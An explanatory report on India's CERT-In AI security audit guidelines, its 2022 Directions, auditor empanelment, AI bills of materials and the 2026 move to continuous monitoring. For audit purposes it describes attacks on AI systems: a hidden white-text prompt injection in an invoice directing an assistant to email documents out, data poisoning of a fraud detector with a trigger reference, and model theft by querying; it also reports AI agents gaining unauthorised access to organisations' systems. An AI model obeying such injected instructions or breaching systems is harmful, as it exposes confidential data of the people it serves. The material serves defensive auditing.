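# AI security audits and continuous monitoring under CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines

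## CERT-In, its 2022 Directions and the meaning of an AI security audit

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber security incidents, issued its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines*. The guidelines ask organisations to sort their AI systems into four risk tiers (low, moderate, high and critical), audit them in nine subject areas, monitor them continuously and keep audit logs for 180 days. Government bodies and private firms must report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. This account relies on press reports, chiefly Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026).

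India has no comprehensive AI statute (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*), so the AI audit guidelines build on older cyber security law. Two of their most quoted requirements, reporting incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days, date from CERT-In's 2022 Directions.

### CERT-In and section 70B

CERT-In has operated since 2004 under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The central government appointed it as the national agency in October 2009 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which gives it its legal mandate. Under sub-section (4), it collects and analyses information on cyber incidents, forecasts them and issues alerts, takes emergency measures, coordinates the response, and publishes guidelines, advisories and similar papers. It also has dedicated teams for the financial and power sectors, which PIB, the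 government's press bureau, described in January 2026. Ministry figures in Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) show recorded incidents rising from about 1.15 million in 2023 to 1.87 million in 2024 and 2.4 million in 2025.

Sub-section (6) lets CERT-In call for information from, and give directions to, "service providers, intermediaries, data centres, body corporate and any other person". An intermediary is a firm that stores or transmits data for others, such as a hosting company or a social network. The Act's definition of a body corporate includes sole proprietorships. Under sub-section (7), anyone who withholds the information or disobeys the direction faces up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore (ten million) rupees, or both.

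The maximum for that fine was one lakh rupees (100,000) until 30 November 2023, when the Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 took effect for the Information Technology Act. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) sets the old and new wording side by side. Several neighbouring offences lost their prison terms and became civil penalties, but section 70B(7) kept its prison term and its maximum fine rose a hundredfold, to one crore rupees. Guidance from 2022 that is still in circulation gives the old figure. A second Jan Vishwas Act followed in 2026, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not include the Information Technology Act in its list of amended statutes. The 2023 Act also raises fines every three years by a tenth of their minimum amount, but this appears not to affect the one-crore maximum because section 70B(7) sets no minimum.

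In its *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), CERT-In undertook to use its power to seek such a punishment "reasonably and on occasions when the non-compliance is deliberate". It added that it would ask for information case by case, after incidents, and that only an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank could demand logs. These are assurances about policy, and the FAQs state that they are not a legal document.

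### Directions, guidelines and advisories

The offence in sub-section (7) covers only failing to supply information that CERT-In has called for and failing to comply with a direction under sub-section (6), so these directions are legally binding.

CERT-In publishes guidelines as one of its functions under sub-section (4) of section 70B, to set out practices it wants organisations to follow over the long run. Section 70B sets no punishment for ignoring them. Section 45 penalises breaches for which the Act sets no other penalty, but it does not cover guidelines because it applies only to breaches of "rules, regulations, directions or orders".

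CERT-In issues advisories under the same sub-section as guidelines, and they have the same legal weight. An advisory, however, warns of a particular threat at a particular time. On 15 October 2026, for example, CERT-In's *Advisories* page carried a warning, rated critical, that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Indian organisations, none of which had noticed. Ignoring the warning would have been unwise, but it would not have been an offence under section 70B(7).

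A guideline can still become binding through other rules or a contract. Banks and securities firms must commission cyber security audits because their regulators, the Reserve Bank of India and the Securities and Exchange Board of India, require it, as Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains. A customer can also write a guideline into a contract. In March 2026 MeitY proposed a more general route, a draft Rule 3(4) for its rules on intermediaries, which *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) summarises. The draft would oblige intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories and guidelines as part of the "due diligence" on which their legal immunity for users' content depends. Until then, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), platforms could contest such advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. An official told Hindustan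 Times in August 2026 that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). The rule would bind only intermediaries, so it would not apply to a hospital merely because the hospital runs a diagnostic model for its own patients.

Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In described its November 2026 document as guidelines and cited no legal provision for them. The 2022 order, by contrast, is a legally binding direction.

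### The 2022 Directions

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), here called the 2022 Directions, are dated 28 April 2022 and were to take effect 60 days later. They apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations, but not to individual citizens. The FAQs extend them to foreign firms that serve users in India. Some provisions cover particular industries. For example, virtual private network providers must keep customer records for five years. Three duties in the Directions matter for AI audits.

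An organisation must report a listed cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. Because the deadline runs from discovery, an organisation that fails to notice an intrusion for three months does not miss the deadline during those months, so the rule has little effect on organisations that cannot detect attacks. The first report may be incomplete, and CERT-In accepts further details "within reasonable time". If an attack on a contractor's servers exposes a client's data, whichever of them notices must report it. Neither can transfer this duty to the other by contract or use a confidentiality clause to justify not reporting.

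Organisations must also enable logging on all their information and communication systems and keep the logs securely for a rolling 180 days. CERT-In can demand the logs after an incident. The Directions require storage within Indian jurisdiction, but under the FAQs logs may also be stored abroad if the organisation can produce them in a reasonable time. The FAQs recommend recording both successful and failed events, and list examples such as firewall, database and ATM switch logs. The list doesn't mention AI models, although CERT-In described it as incomplete.

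The third duty is to synchronise clocks. Every system must take its time, directly or indirectly, from servers at the National Informatics Centre or the National Physical Laboratory, or from another accurate source that does not deviate from them. Otherwise, logs can put events in the wrong order. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on a server whose clock is four minutes fast, and an attacker uses the chatbot to pull customer records from a database with a correct clock. The logs will show the records leaving the database almost four minutes before anyone asked for them. An investigator may then rule out the chatbot as the cause, and automatic alarms triggered by one event shortly following another may never go off.

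An annexe to the 2022 Directions lists twenty types of incident that organisations must report within six hours. The last is "Attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. The duty to report attacks on AI systems therefore predates the AI audit guidelines by more than four years, and it is binding and backed by a criminal penalty.

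The scope of that duty is less clear. CERT-In wrote in the FAQs that the six-hour limit applies to listed incidents that also meet one of several criteria: severe incidents on public information infrastructure, data breaches or leaks, large-scale or very frequent incidents, and incidents that affect human safety. An attack on a retailer's AI system that quietly corrupts its internal sales forecasts may meet none of these criteria. The annexe does not include them, and the FAQs cannot amend the law, so a cautious company would report the attack anyway. Business Standard describes the November 2026 guidelines as covering all AI-related security incidents and does not mention the criteria.

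The FAQs limit what companies must report in two other ways. They define a cyber security incident as a real or suspected event that violates a security policy and results in unauthorised access or use, disruption of a service, or unauthorised changes to data. If a model gives a customer a wrong answer without being manipulated, that is not by itself such an incident. The FAQs also treat reporting a vulnerability as voluntary if no incident is connected with it. On that reading, a company whose own testers find a way to trick its chatbot before any attacker does would not have to report it.

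### What an audit is

The 2022 Directions set out what organisations should do after a security incident. An audit is meant to find weaknesses before one happens. The auditor compares the state of a system with a set of requirements and bases any conclusions on evidence that another competent person could check. The system might be, for example, a bank's customer assistant that is built on a language model and can look up account balances.

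To set the scope, the bank, as the auditee (the organisation under audit), first agrees with the auditor which systems to examine and against which requirements. Anything they leave out goes unexamined, so CERT-In's 2025 audit rules call for a complete and current inventory of assets to determine the scope, as Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines* stresses. For the assistant, the scope might include the model, the account database, the software that connects them, and the outside company that supplies the model.

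The auditor then gathers evidence from settings, logs, contracts, interviews and test results. If a manager claims that only the support team can read customers' conversations, the auditor can check this against the list of accounts with access and the log of who opened the conversations last month. Where the evidence falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a finding, for example that forty former employees can still open the conversations. Under the 2025 rules, auditors rate each finding critical, high, medium or low, with a repair deadline based on the rating, according to *CERT-In issues unified cyber security audit rules*.

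Repair, or remediation, is the auditee's job. The bank deletes the forty accounts and should also change the procedure that left them open. The auditor then does a re-test, which means repeating the check that exposed the problem instead of accepting the bank's word that it is fixed. The auditor closes the finding only if the problem has gone.

People often use "audit" loosely for two narrower exercises, vulnerability scans and penetration tests. In a vulnerability scan, an automated tool compares the software versions and settings on a network with a catalogue of known weaknesses and lists the matches. It can run daily, but it finds only what the catalogue contains. In a penetration test, skilled people attack the system with the owner's permission and within agreed limits, to see how far they can get. They can combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in, which a scanner rarely does.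 A penetration test can prove that a way in exists, but not that there is none, because the testers may miss one in the time they have.

Neither exercise would ordinarily show whether anyone at the bank approved the assistant's access to account data, or whether the logs go back 180 days. An audit covers such questions and uses scan and penetration test results as part of its evidence. Mondaq notes that CERT-In's 2025 rules list vulnerability assessments, penetration tests and audits of AI systems as separate kinds of engagement.

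### Why AI systems need further checks

All of this applies to an AI system, which also runs on servers with passwords and network connections. But while an auditor can read the code that determines how conventional software behaves, a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted to fit a body of data. Nobody can read those numbers and list what the model will do. Some weaknesses therefore don't show up in a check of the code and the network.

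One way to attack an AI system is to corrupt its training data, which is called data poisoning. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. A gang opens accounts and for a year makes small, genuine payments that all carry the same odd reference text. The detector learns to associate that text with honest payments, and the gang then puts it on large fraudulent transfers. CERT-In described something similar in 2022, when it explained that the AI entry in its list of incidents covered the use of "deceptive data" to corrupt a model. A scan of the detector's server would find nothing wrong, so an auditor has to ask where the data came from, who could influence it and how the model treats unusual patterns.

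Prompt injection needs no access to the training data. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming invoices and can send email. A supplier's invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, confidential documents leave the company even though no one stole a password or exploited a conventional software flaw. The auditor tests for this by giving the assistant documents that contain malicious instructions, and also asks whether the assistant needs to be able to send email at all.

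Re-testing such a weakness takes more attempts than re-testing a deleted account, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If an injection succeeds on average once in twenty independent attempts, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that ten attempts will all fail, so an auditor learns little from ten failures. The auditor would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

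An outsider can also steal a model by asking it questions. Suppose a lender's website returns an exact credit score, calculated as a weighted sum of ten facts about the applicant plus a constant. The formula has eleven unknown numbers, so a competitor who submits eleven suitably chosen fictitious applications gets eleven equations and can solve for all of them. Larger models are harder to copy exactly, so the thief collects many thousands of questions and answers and trains an imitation on them. The imitation will be approximate but may be good enough to sell or to practise attacks on. Each request looks like ordinary business, but the volume and pattern of requests can reveal the theft. The auditor therefore checks whether the lender limits and monitors requests, and whether it needs to show exact scores.

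The remaining difficulty is that the model can change after the audit, even without an attacker. Suppose the bank's assistant passes its audit in March, including a test with 500 hostile prompts. In April the outside supplier replaces the model with a newer version that is better at most things but follows instructions hidden in documents, which the old one ignored. The bank has not changed its own code. The audit report still describes the March model accurately, but customers are now talking to a different one. The bank will learn of the change only if it records which version is running and tests the new model with the 500 prompts as well.

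## Empanelled auditors and the 2025 audit guidelines

The bank could run its 500 hostile prompts itself, but for a formal audit it would usually hire an outside firm. CERT-In keeps a list of firms it has tested and approved for this work, which it calls empanelled auditing organisations. In January 2026, PIB reported that there were 231 of them. Organisations in critical sectors may use only listed firms for their mandatory audits. The 2025 audit guidelines set out how these firms and their clients should work together.

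### How a firm joins the list

CERT-In (2020) described the empanelment procedure in version 7 of its instructions to applicants, and may have changed details since. An applicant needs at least five completed security audits, at least five technical staff who can carry out vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, and people with recognised qualifications such as Certified Information Systems Auditor. CERT-In prefers three years of experience, but start-ups and small firms can ask it to relax the experience requirements.

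An applicant firm first submits details of its last five audits and two of the actual reports. CERT-In refuses sample reports, and the firm may black out only financial information. If the firm has signed a non-disclosure agreement with the client, CERT-In offers its own undertaking to keep the report confidential.

The firm then takes two practical tests. For the first, CERT-In supplies two virtual machines with known flaws, which the firm examines at its own premises. The second is online, against a test system that CERT-In runs. To pass each test, the firm must find at least 90 percent of the flaws on a master list that CERT-In draws up beforehand. Minor and severe flaws count equally, and flaws not on the list don't count. A firm that fails either test twice must wait a year before it can apply again.

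Firms that pass both tests meet CERT-In's technical committee, which questions their staff about how they found the flaws and how an attacker could use them. A government agency then checks the background of the firm and its technical staff, and can reject the firm despite its test results. In a letter of October 2019, CERT-In said that the Ministry of Home Affairs vets auditors, and told government organisations to get the ministry's clearance before hiring any non-Indian firm. The Department of Telecommunications passed the letter on to its offices in *IT Security auditing requirements of Government organizations and critical sectors* (2019).

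A place on the list lasts three years. To renew it, a firm must repeat the online test and the interview. A Delhi High Court case shows how strictly CERT-In marks the test. Trusted Info Systems, which had been on the list since 2016, found 13 of 20 flaws in September 2020, when it needed 18. In a second test in January 2021, it scored 70 percent. The firm objected that it had reported 382 vulnerabilities in the first test and 398 in the second, and asked for the master list of flaws to see what it had missed. CERT-In answered that it uses the same test systems for three years and that the master list draws on real flaws from audits of government bodies. Justice Prasad (2023) accepted this in *Trusted Info Systems Private Limited vs Indian Computer Emergency Response Team* and dismissed the petition. Keeping the master list secret protects the test, but it also prevents a firm that fails from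 finding out exactly where its methods fall short.

The 2020 tests covered conventional systems and included nothing specific to AI. Clients have to learn about a firm's particular skills from the "snapshot" that CERT-In publishes for each auditor. According to the *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), the snapshot lists the firm's technical staff and their skills, the tools they use, and how many audits the firm carried out in the past twelve months, by sector and by type. Only people the firm has declared there may work on an audit or sign the report.

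The snapshot also lets a client judge whether the firm has time for the job. India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) advises its trading members to ask how many other members an auditor serves and how large its team is. A firm with six auditors and sixty clients, for instance, can give each client little more than one person-month a year.

### A yearly audit, and for whom it is compulsory

Under the 2025 audit guidelines, an organisation should have a comprehensive audit of all its information and communication systems at least once a year. Regulators may demand more frequent audits, and organisations with critical systems may choose them.

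Aryan (2025) reported in Business Standard that CERT-In had made the yearly third-party audit mandatory, and that this was its first such directive for the private sector. The guidelines themselves are less definite. CERT-In declares them "binding" on empanelled auditors and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions", but doesn't specify which provisions. Elsewhere it calls them a reference for organisations that must, or want to, have their security evaluated. The clause on yearly audits uses the word "should". CERT-In mentions its power under section 70B to issue directions, which carry a criminal penalty, but doesn't state that it is using that power here.

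Auditors have to comply because CERT-In can remove them from its list. For an auditee, the duty is clearest when it comes from a regulator or a contract. NSE has told the firms it oversees that they "shall follow" the guidelines. Government departments write similar terms into their orders. One order, which the auditing firm AAATECH (2026) disclosed to investors, requires the firm to follow government-issued guidelines as well as industry standards. A private company with no such regulator or contract could reasonably argue that the yearly audit is only a recommendation, though the word "binding" would weaken its case.

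### From inventory to test plan

Suppose the bank accepts the duty and prepares its yearly audit. It derives the scope from its inventory of hardware and software. CERT-In expects the scope to cover applications, networks, databases, cloud services and the interfaces between programs, and to include test and development systems as well as those that customers use. The scope should also include risks from suppliers. The bank's internal audit team checks the scope with the chief information security officer. The report must show the date of the inventory so that readers can tell, for example, that a list made in May would not include a system installed in June.

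The bank cannot narrow the scope at will. Every audit must check compliance with the 2022 Directions, so the auditor will look at the six-hour reporting procedure, the 180 days of logs and the clocks even if the bank asked only for a website test. A checklist of 282 control points applies by default to critical applications in government ministries that hold sensitive personal data. If the auditor cannot access a system within the scope, they must name the system and give the reason in the report, and tell CERT-In.

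Under the guidelines, auditors should not assess an application built without secure design and development practices. They should instead inform the client in writing, with a copy to CERT-In. This exclusion is harder to defend than the others because, although it puts pressure on developers, it leaves some of the applications most likely to contain serious flaws unaudited until someone rebuilds them.

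An audit's scope is harder to set when outside suppliers are involved. For websites, CERT-In divides responsibility according to who controls each part. The company that runs the server has the server audited, and the company that owns the site has its own content and software audited. CERT-In gives no equivalent rule for an AI model hosted by a supplier. By analogy, the bank would be responsible for its instructions to the model, its customer data and the software that connects them, and the supplier would be responsible for the model. This leaves open who tests the interaction between the bank's systems and the model, where prompt injection causes harm.

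The bank then signs a contract, which should run for two to three years for critical or widely used applications so that the same auditor can return at set intervals. The contract specifies the standards, the timetable, the form of the report and the follow-up audit. A separate non-disclosure agreement must be in place before work starts. If either side later wants to change the scope, for example because the auditor finds an unlisted server, it must propose the change in writing and both sides must approve it.

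The bank also approves the individual auditors before testing begins. CERT-In's *Auditor Guidelines* (2023) already called for documented approval of the team. The bank should interview the auditors, verify their qualifications and check their identity papers. CERT-In bars auditing firms from sending freelancers, interns, new graduates, moonlighters, outside consultants or employees working out their notice.

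The auditor's tools need approval as well. The firm lists the software it plans to install, tries it in a controlled environment and shows the bank the results. The bank's system administrator is present when the firm installs it. The firm needs written permission for penetration tests, tests that could interrupt a service and tests that try to trick employees.

### Testing and evidence

CERT-In advises the bank to tell only a few key people when the tests are, because a department that expects auditors may tighten its security for the week and relax it afterwards. For the same reason, the bank should avoid unusual changes to its network during the audit. If testers need privileged accounts, the bank creates temporary ones and closes them at the end.

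The auditor may not rely on automated tools alone. CERT-In also rejects short lists of common flaws, such as the OWASP Top 10 for web applications, as an audit standard, and directs auditors to fuller testing manuals. A tester who checks only those ten categories can report a website clean and miss a flaw in how it approves loans, because that flaw falls outside all ten. If a system has to stay available, such as one that controls machinery, the auditor should observe it passively and avoid attacks that might stop it.

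The auditor rechecks the previous year's findings and marks any that remain as repeat observations. Separate reviewers within the firm check the testers' work. If a tester finds signs of a break-in, the auditor must report it immediately to both the bank and CERT-In. The auditor tells the bank about critical and high-severity flaws as testers find them, before the report is ready.

The auditor must attach objective evidence for every finding to the report. In a compliance audit, the auditor also records evidence for the requirements that the bank meets. The contract should give the bank a right to the auditors' working notes, and the bank should ask for them when the audit ends. The notes show next year's auditor which parts of a system the first team examined closely and which it only sampled.

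### Severity and likelihood: CVSS and EPSS

The auditor has to rank the flaws with two scores. One is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0.0 to 10.0. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires a password, and how much data or control a successful attacker gains. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) classifies a score of 9.0 or more as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

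The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

The two can disagree sharply. Suppose the auditor finds two flaws at the bank (the figures are invented):

| | Flaw A, in a reporting tool | Flaw B, in the customer portal |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.1 (critical) | 6.5 (medium) |
| EPSS | 0.002 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | Severe damage, but a 1 in 500 chance of attacks within 30 days | Limited damage, but attacks are very likely |

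If the bank relied on CVSS alone, it would repair A first and might leave B for weeks, during which attackers would probably be using B somewhere. If it relied on EPSS alone, it might never repair A, a flaw that could give an intruder control of the whole server. A sensible bank would repair B at once and A soon after. EPSS also describes attacks everywhere and doesn't account for the bank's own network, so B can wait if the portal is closed to the public this month.

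CERT-In requires both scores but gives no formula for combining them. The auditor sorts flaws by CVSS, with EPSS as a supplement, and repair deadlines follow severity. Applying these rules mechanically gives flaw A the shorter deadline. Under CERT-In's 2026 guidelines for technology suppliers, the deadline also depends on the likelihood of an attack. A supplier should fix a high-severity flaw in ordinary IT within 7 days if attackers could probably exploit it using AI, compared with 15 days for other identified or reported flaws.

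The system works best for known flaws in widely used software. CERT-In tells auditors to give each finding a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws, but many findings have none. The forty forgotten accounts of former employees are a mistake in one bank's procedures, and a prompt injection that works only because of how the bank set up its assistant is also specific to that bank. EPSS scores only flaws in the CVE catalogue, so auditors have to estimate the likelihood of an attack themselves when a finding has no CVE number. An audit of an AI system will probably produce many findings of this kind.

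### Report, repair and follow-up

The report opens with a summary for the board that explains the technical findings as business risks. The body describes the scope, methods, tools, people and limitations, including what the auditors tested only by sample. The report is signed first by the auditors who did the work, then by a reviewer from outside the team, and finally by the head of the auditing firm. In a closing meeting, the auditor presents the main risks to the bank's senior management, and they agree on fixes and dates.

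If the bank decides to leave a flaw unfixed, perhaps because the old system will be retired in three months, the head of the organisation must authorise that decision. After the repairs, the auditor carries out the follow-up audit. The auditor issues the final report only after the bank has closed the vulnerabilities and the auditor has checked the application in live operation. If the auditor examined only a test copy, the auditor must state this in the report.

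The audit certificate and report should include the version of each application, a timestamp and a hash value. A hash value is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone can later recalculate it to check whether the software in use is the software the auditor tested. Developers should avoid changing the code after the certificate is issued.

A bank can calculate a hash of a program it holds on its own servers. If a supplier hosts the model behind the bank's assistant, the bank has no file to hash and depends on the version number the supplier gives it. When the model changes, the bank itself must decide whether the change is major or minor. CERT-In requires a new audit for major changes, such as a system overhaul or a new configuration that affects sensitive data, but not for minor ones. Its examples do not mention AI models. A new model with access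 to customers' accounts could well count as major, but the bank has an incentive to classify it as minor to avoid another audit.

### What each side answers for

CERT-In holds the audited organisation, especially its top management, responsible for security. Managers must approve the audit programme, the scope and the repairs. The organisation may seek expert help but cannot hand the whole process to a consultant who sets the scope, chooses the auditor and reports the results. Its annual report should state how often it is audited and broadly what the audits cover, without revealing any vulnerabilities. Between formal audits, its own qualified staff should carry out continuous assessments.

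The auditor's first duty is independence, which is difficult because the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. CERT-In tries to limit this conflict by saying that the fee should not depend on the outcome or on the approval of a closure report. A contract that pays only on delivery of the final report would undermine this rule, because the auditor can issue that report only after the flaws are closed and would gain from marking them closed too readily. Auditors may not accept gifts. A firm has a conflict of interest if it audits a security control it installed or flaws it will repair. If a client presses an auditor to change its findings, the auditor should report this to CERT-In.

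An audit also leaves the auditor with detailed information that someone could use to break into the client's systems. The auditing firm must therefore store client data only in India and encrypt it on auditors' laptops. At the end of the project, the firm wipes the laptops and gives the client a certificate of deletion, but it may keep the report. If the contract sets no retention period, the firm keeps project data for one year. It needs the client's written authorisation to share any of this data with an overseas partner, which matters to the Indian branches of international firms.

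CERT-In is an exception to this confidentiality. Within five days of completing an audit, the auditor must send it information about the audit in a prescribed format, including the report and metadata (details such as the audit's type and dates). The auditor doesn't need the client's consent but must tell the client about this rule before starting. CERT-In promises to keep the material confidential and to use it for purposes such as quality control and benchmarks.

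The guidelines do not define when an audit is complete. They mention completion after the assessment and the re-validation of repairs, which suggests that the five days start at the end of the whole process. If the bank takes four months to repair its flaws, CERT-In may receive the report more than four months after the auditor found them. The separate duty to immediately report break-ins covers the most urgent cases, but until the report arrives, CERT-In could remain unaware of a serious flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

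### Sanctions for poor audits

CERT-In can send its own people to join an audit, and it can demand information about any project that a firm carried out while on the list. It also collects complaints and comments from clients. If an audit turns out to be poor, CERT-In has four grades of sanction:

| Sanction | Examples of grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | A first adverse report, with at most two missed vulnerabilities; poor samples or conclusions; a first failure to supply data to CERT-In | The firm explains itself, reports on corrective action and gives a written commitment |
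| Suspension | Several reports of missed vulnerabilities; repeated failures of planning or coverage; problems that appear soon after an audit | CERT-In lifts the suspension once it is satisfied with the corrections |
| Removal from the list | Malpractice, substandard service or failure to cover the agreed scope | Action under the government's procurement rules, which can bar the firm from public contracts |
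| Legal action | Breach of trust, breaking into systems, or damage to the client | Prosecution or other proceedings under the applicable laws |

These sanctions can work only after someone discovers the missed vulnerabilities, and that will often be an attacker or the next auditor. A client that wanted an easy audit is unlikely to complain about a lax one. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on CERT-In's own checks, but the guidelines set no minimum number of them. The guidelines also have no comparable scale of sanctions for auditees that withhold systems from the scope or ignore the findings.

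### AI system audits in the 2025 guidelines

The 2025 audit guidelines list 26 types of engagement, two of which concern AI by name. The first is the AI system audit. CERT-In defines it in one sentence, as an evaluation of a system's security, "ethical alignment", transparency, data integrity and resistance to deliberate manipulation. CERT-In doesn't explain how to measure any of these, and none of the testing manuals it names is specific to AI. Resistance to manipulation would cover the prompt injections and poisoned data described earlier. "Ethical alignment" goes beyond security, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about it without either making a mistake.

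Organisations "may" carry out the engagements on the list. The yearly audit must cover all information and communication systems, which would include an AI system's servers and software, but the guidelines do not explicitly require it to include the special AI evaluation. A bank could therefore have its AI assistant's server, passwords and network connections audited every year without ever having the assistant tested with hostile prompts.

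The second type is an audit of software, quantum computing and AI bills of materials, which list a product's components. According to CERT-In, the auditor checks open-source and third-party components for known vulnerabilities, licensing problems and supply chain risks, and verifies secure development practices and compliance with regulations.

### What an AIBOM lists

Sixteen days before the audit guidelines, CERT-In had published a description of what the AI inventory should contain. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025), whose title refers to the software bill of materials, define an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) as a comprehensive list of the components used to build, train and deploy AI models. The minimum is nineteen elements, which fall roughly into four groups:

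| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, version, type, developer and licences |
| Components | Software dependencies, models and algorithms, hardware, sources of training data, and the datasets themselves |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, intended uses, and uses for which the model is unsuitable |
| Condition | Performance measures, security requirements, known vulnerabilities, environmental impact, and a digital signature |

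Suppose researchers announce that a software library used to load AI models contains a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer. A bank with current AIBOMs can search their lists of software dependencies and find the affected systems within minutes. Without AIBOMs, it has to ask every team and supplier whether they use the library, and some will not know. If a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, the bank can also use its AIBOMs to look up which of its models were trained on it.

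The library's presence does not prove that the system is vulnerable, because the model may never call the faulty function. CERT-In therefore tells government suppliers to issue a second document, a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), when a flaw is discovered. The supplier uses it to state whether the product is affected, unaffected, fixed or still under investigation. The customer uses both documents to decide what to repair first.

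An AIBOM's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. The digital signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can sign an incomplete list. Datasets are the hardest part to document, since a company that adapts another firm's model may have no record of the data that firm used to train it. None of the nineteen elements expressly covers the operator's instructions to a model or the tools it may use, such as the ability to send email, though these largely determine what a successful prompt injection can do. CERT-In separately advises recording "configuration settings" so that others can reproduce a model's results, which could capture some of this information.

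CERT-In directs government bodies, the public sector and essential services to keep an AIBOM for every AI system they use, buy or develop, and to require one from suppliers. These organisations should start with high-risk models, update the inventory whenever a component changes and audit it regularly for accuracy and completeness. AZB & Partners' *CERT-In’s New BOM Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. In June 2026 CERT-In also asked technology suppliers to provide bills of materials, including those for AI, to their Indian customers and to CERT-In, and to keep them up to date.

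International work has so far gone further on ordinary software. CISA, the American cyber security agency, updated its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July 2026 with partners from several countries, and CERT-In is among the agencies named on it. An AI system also needs this kind of software inventory, which the auditor can compare with what is installed. The auditor often has nothing to compare the training data entries with. The auditor can ask for download records, licences and the scripts that prepared the data, and if the supplier has kept none of them, the auditor reports that nobody can verify that part of the AIBOM.

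## April to October 2026: the move from yearly audits to continuous checks

If a flaw appears a week after the yearly audit, the auditor will not see it for another 51 weeks. Between April and October 2026, CERT-In published two advisories, a set of defensive recommendations, and guidelines for technology suppliers. In all four, it warned that AI was speeding up attacks.

### The advisory of 26 April

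CERT-In rated the first advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", high severity. Frontier models are the most advanced AI models available. CERT-In warned that they could find software flaws, write exploits (code that uses a flaw) and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Claude Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic. Kumar (2026), in *India Raises the Alarm*, adds that serious attacks no longer require the resources of a state or an organised criminal ring.

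The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had issued a similar warning eleven days earlier. It wrote in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours.

In April, CERT-In mostly recommended carrying out familiar security measures faster. Dhanam's *AI cyber threat alert* lists checking logs more often, setting alarms for unusual activity, requiring a second proof of identity on all internet-facing systems, and fixing critical flaws within 24 hours. CERT-In also told organisations to treat outdated software and old virtual private networks as high risks.

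It also expected them to prepare for several attacks at once. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) argues that many companies' emergency plans would fail in that situation, because they typically assume a single incident and a response that takes days, and involve lawyers and regulators only later. A company with six hours to report to CERT-In doesn't have time to work that way, so the firm recommends choosing the technical, legal and regulatory contacts in advance.

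The April advisory doesn't have the legal force of the 2022 Directions. Khaitan & Co agrees but argues that high-severity advisories are becoming compliance benchmarks in practice. The firm says CERT-In has asked organisations in past enforcement matters to show that they followed the relevant advisories, but it gives no example, so the claim is hard to assess. In finance, binding rules could come from bodies other than CERT-In. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank leaders in April together with the Reserve Bank and CERT-In, and the securities regulator began forming a task force on AI-related threats.

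### The argument of the 2026 Blueprint

A month later, CERT-In explained its reasons at length in *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), a 38-page document dated 25 May and here called the 2026 Blueprint. It is meant for organisations in general, whether or not they run their own AI systems.

CERT-In argues that AI helps attackers find exposed systems, discover flaws in them and write exploits faster, and lets less skilled people do all three. Organisations also depend on more cloud services, suppliers and connections between programs, so there is more to attack, and one flawed component can affect many organisations. CERT-In concludes that how long a weakness stays open has become a critical risk in itself. It says organisations "can no longer rely solely on periodic assessments" and should add continuous monitoring, rapid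 repair and continuous audits.

If flaws appear at random times and an organisation finds them only at scheduled checks, the average flaw goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks. That is six months with yearly checks, about 15 days with monthly checks, and 12 hours with daily checks. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that an attacker built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then aimed it at government customers of the security firm Dream. Even daily checks would often find a flaw only after an attacker that fast had a working exploit.

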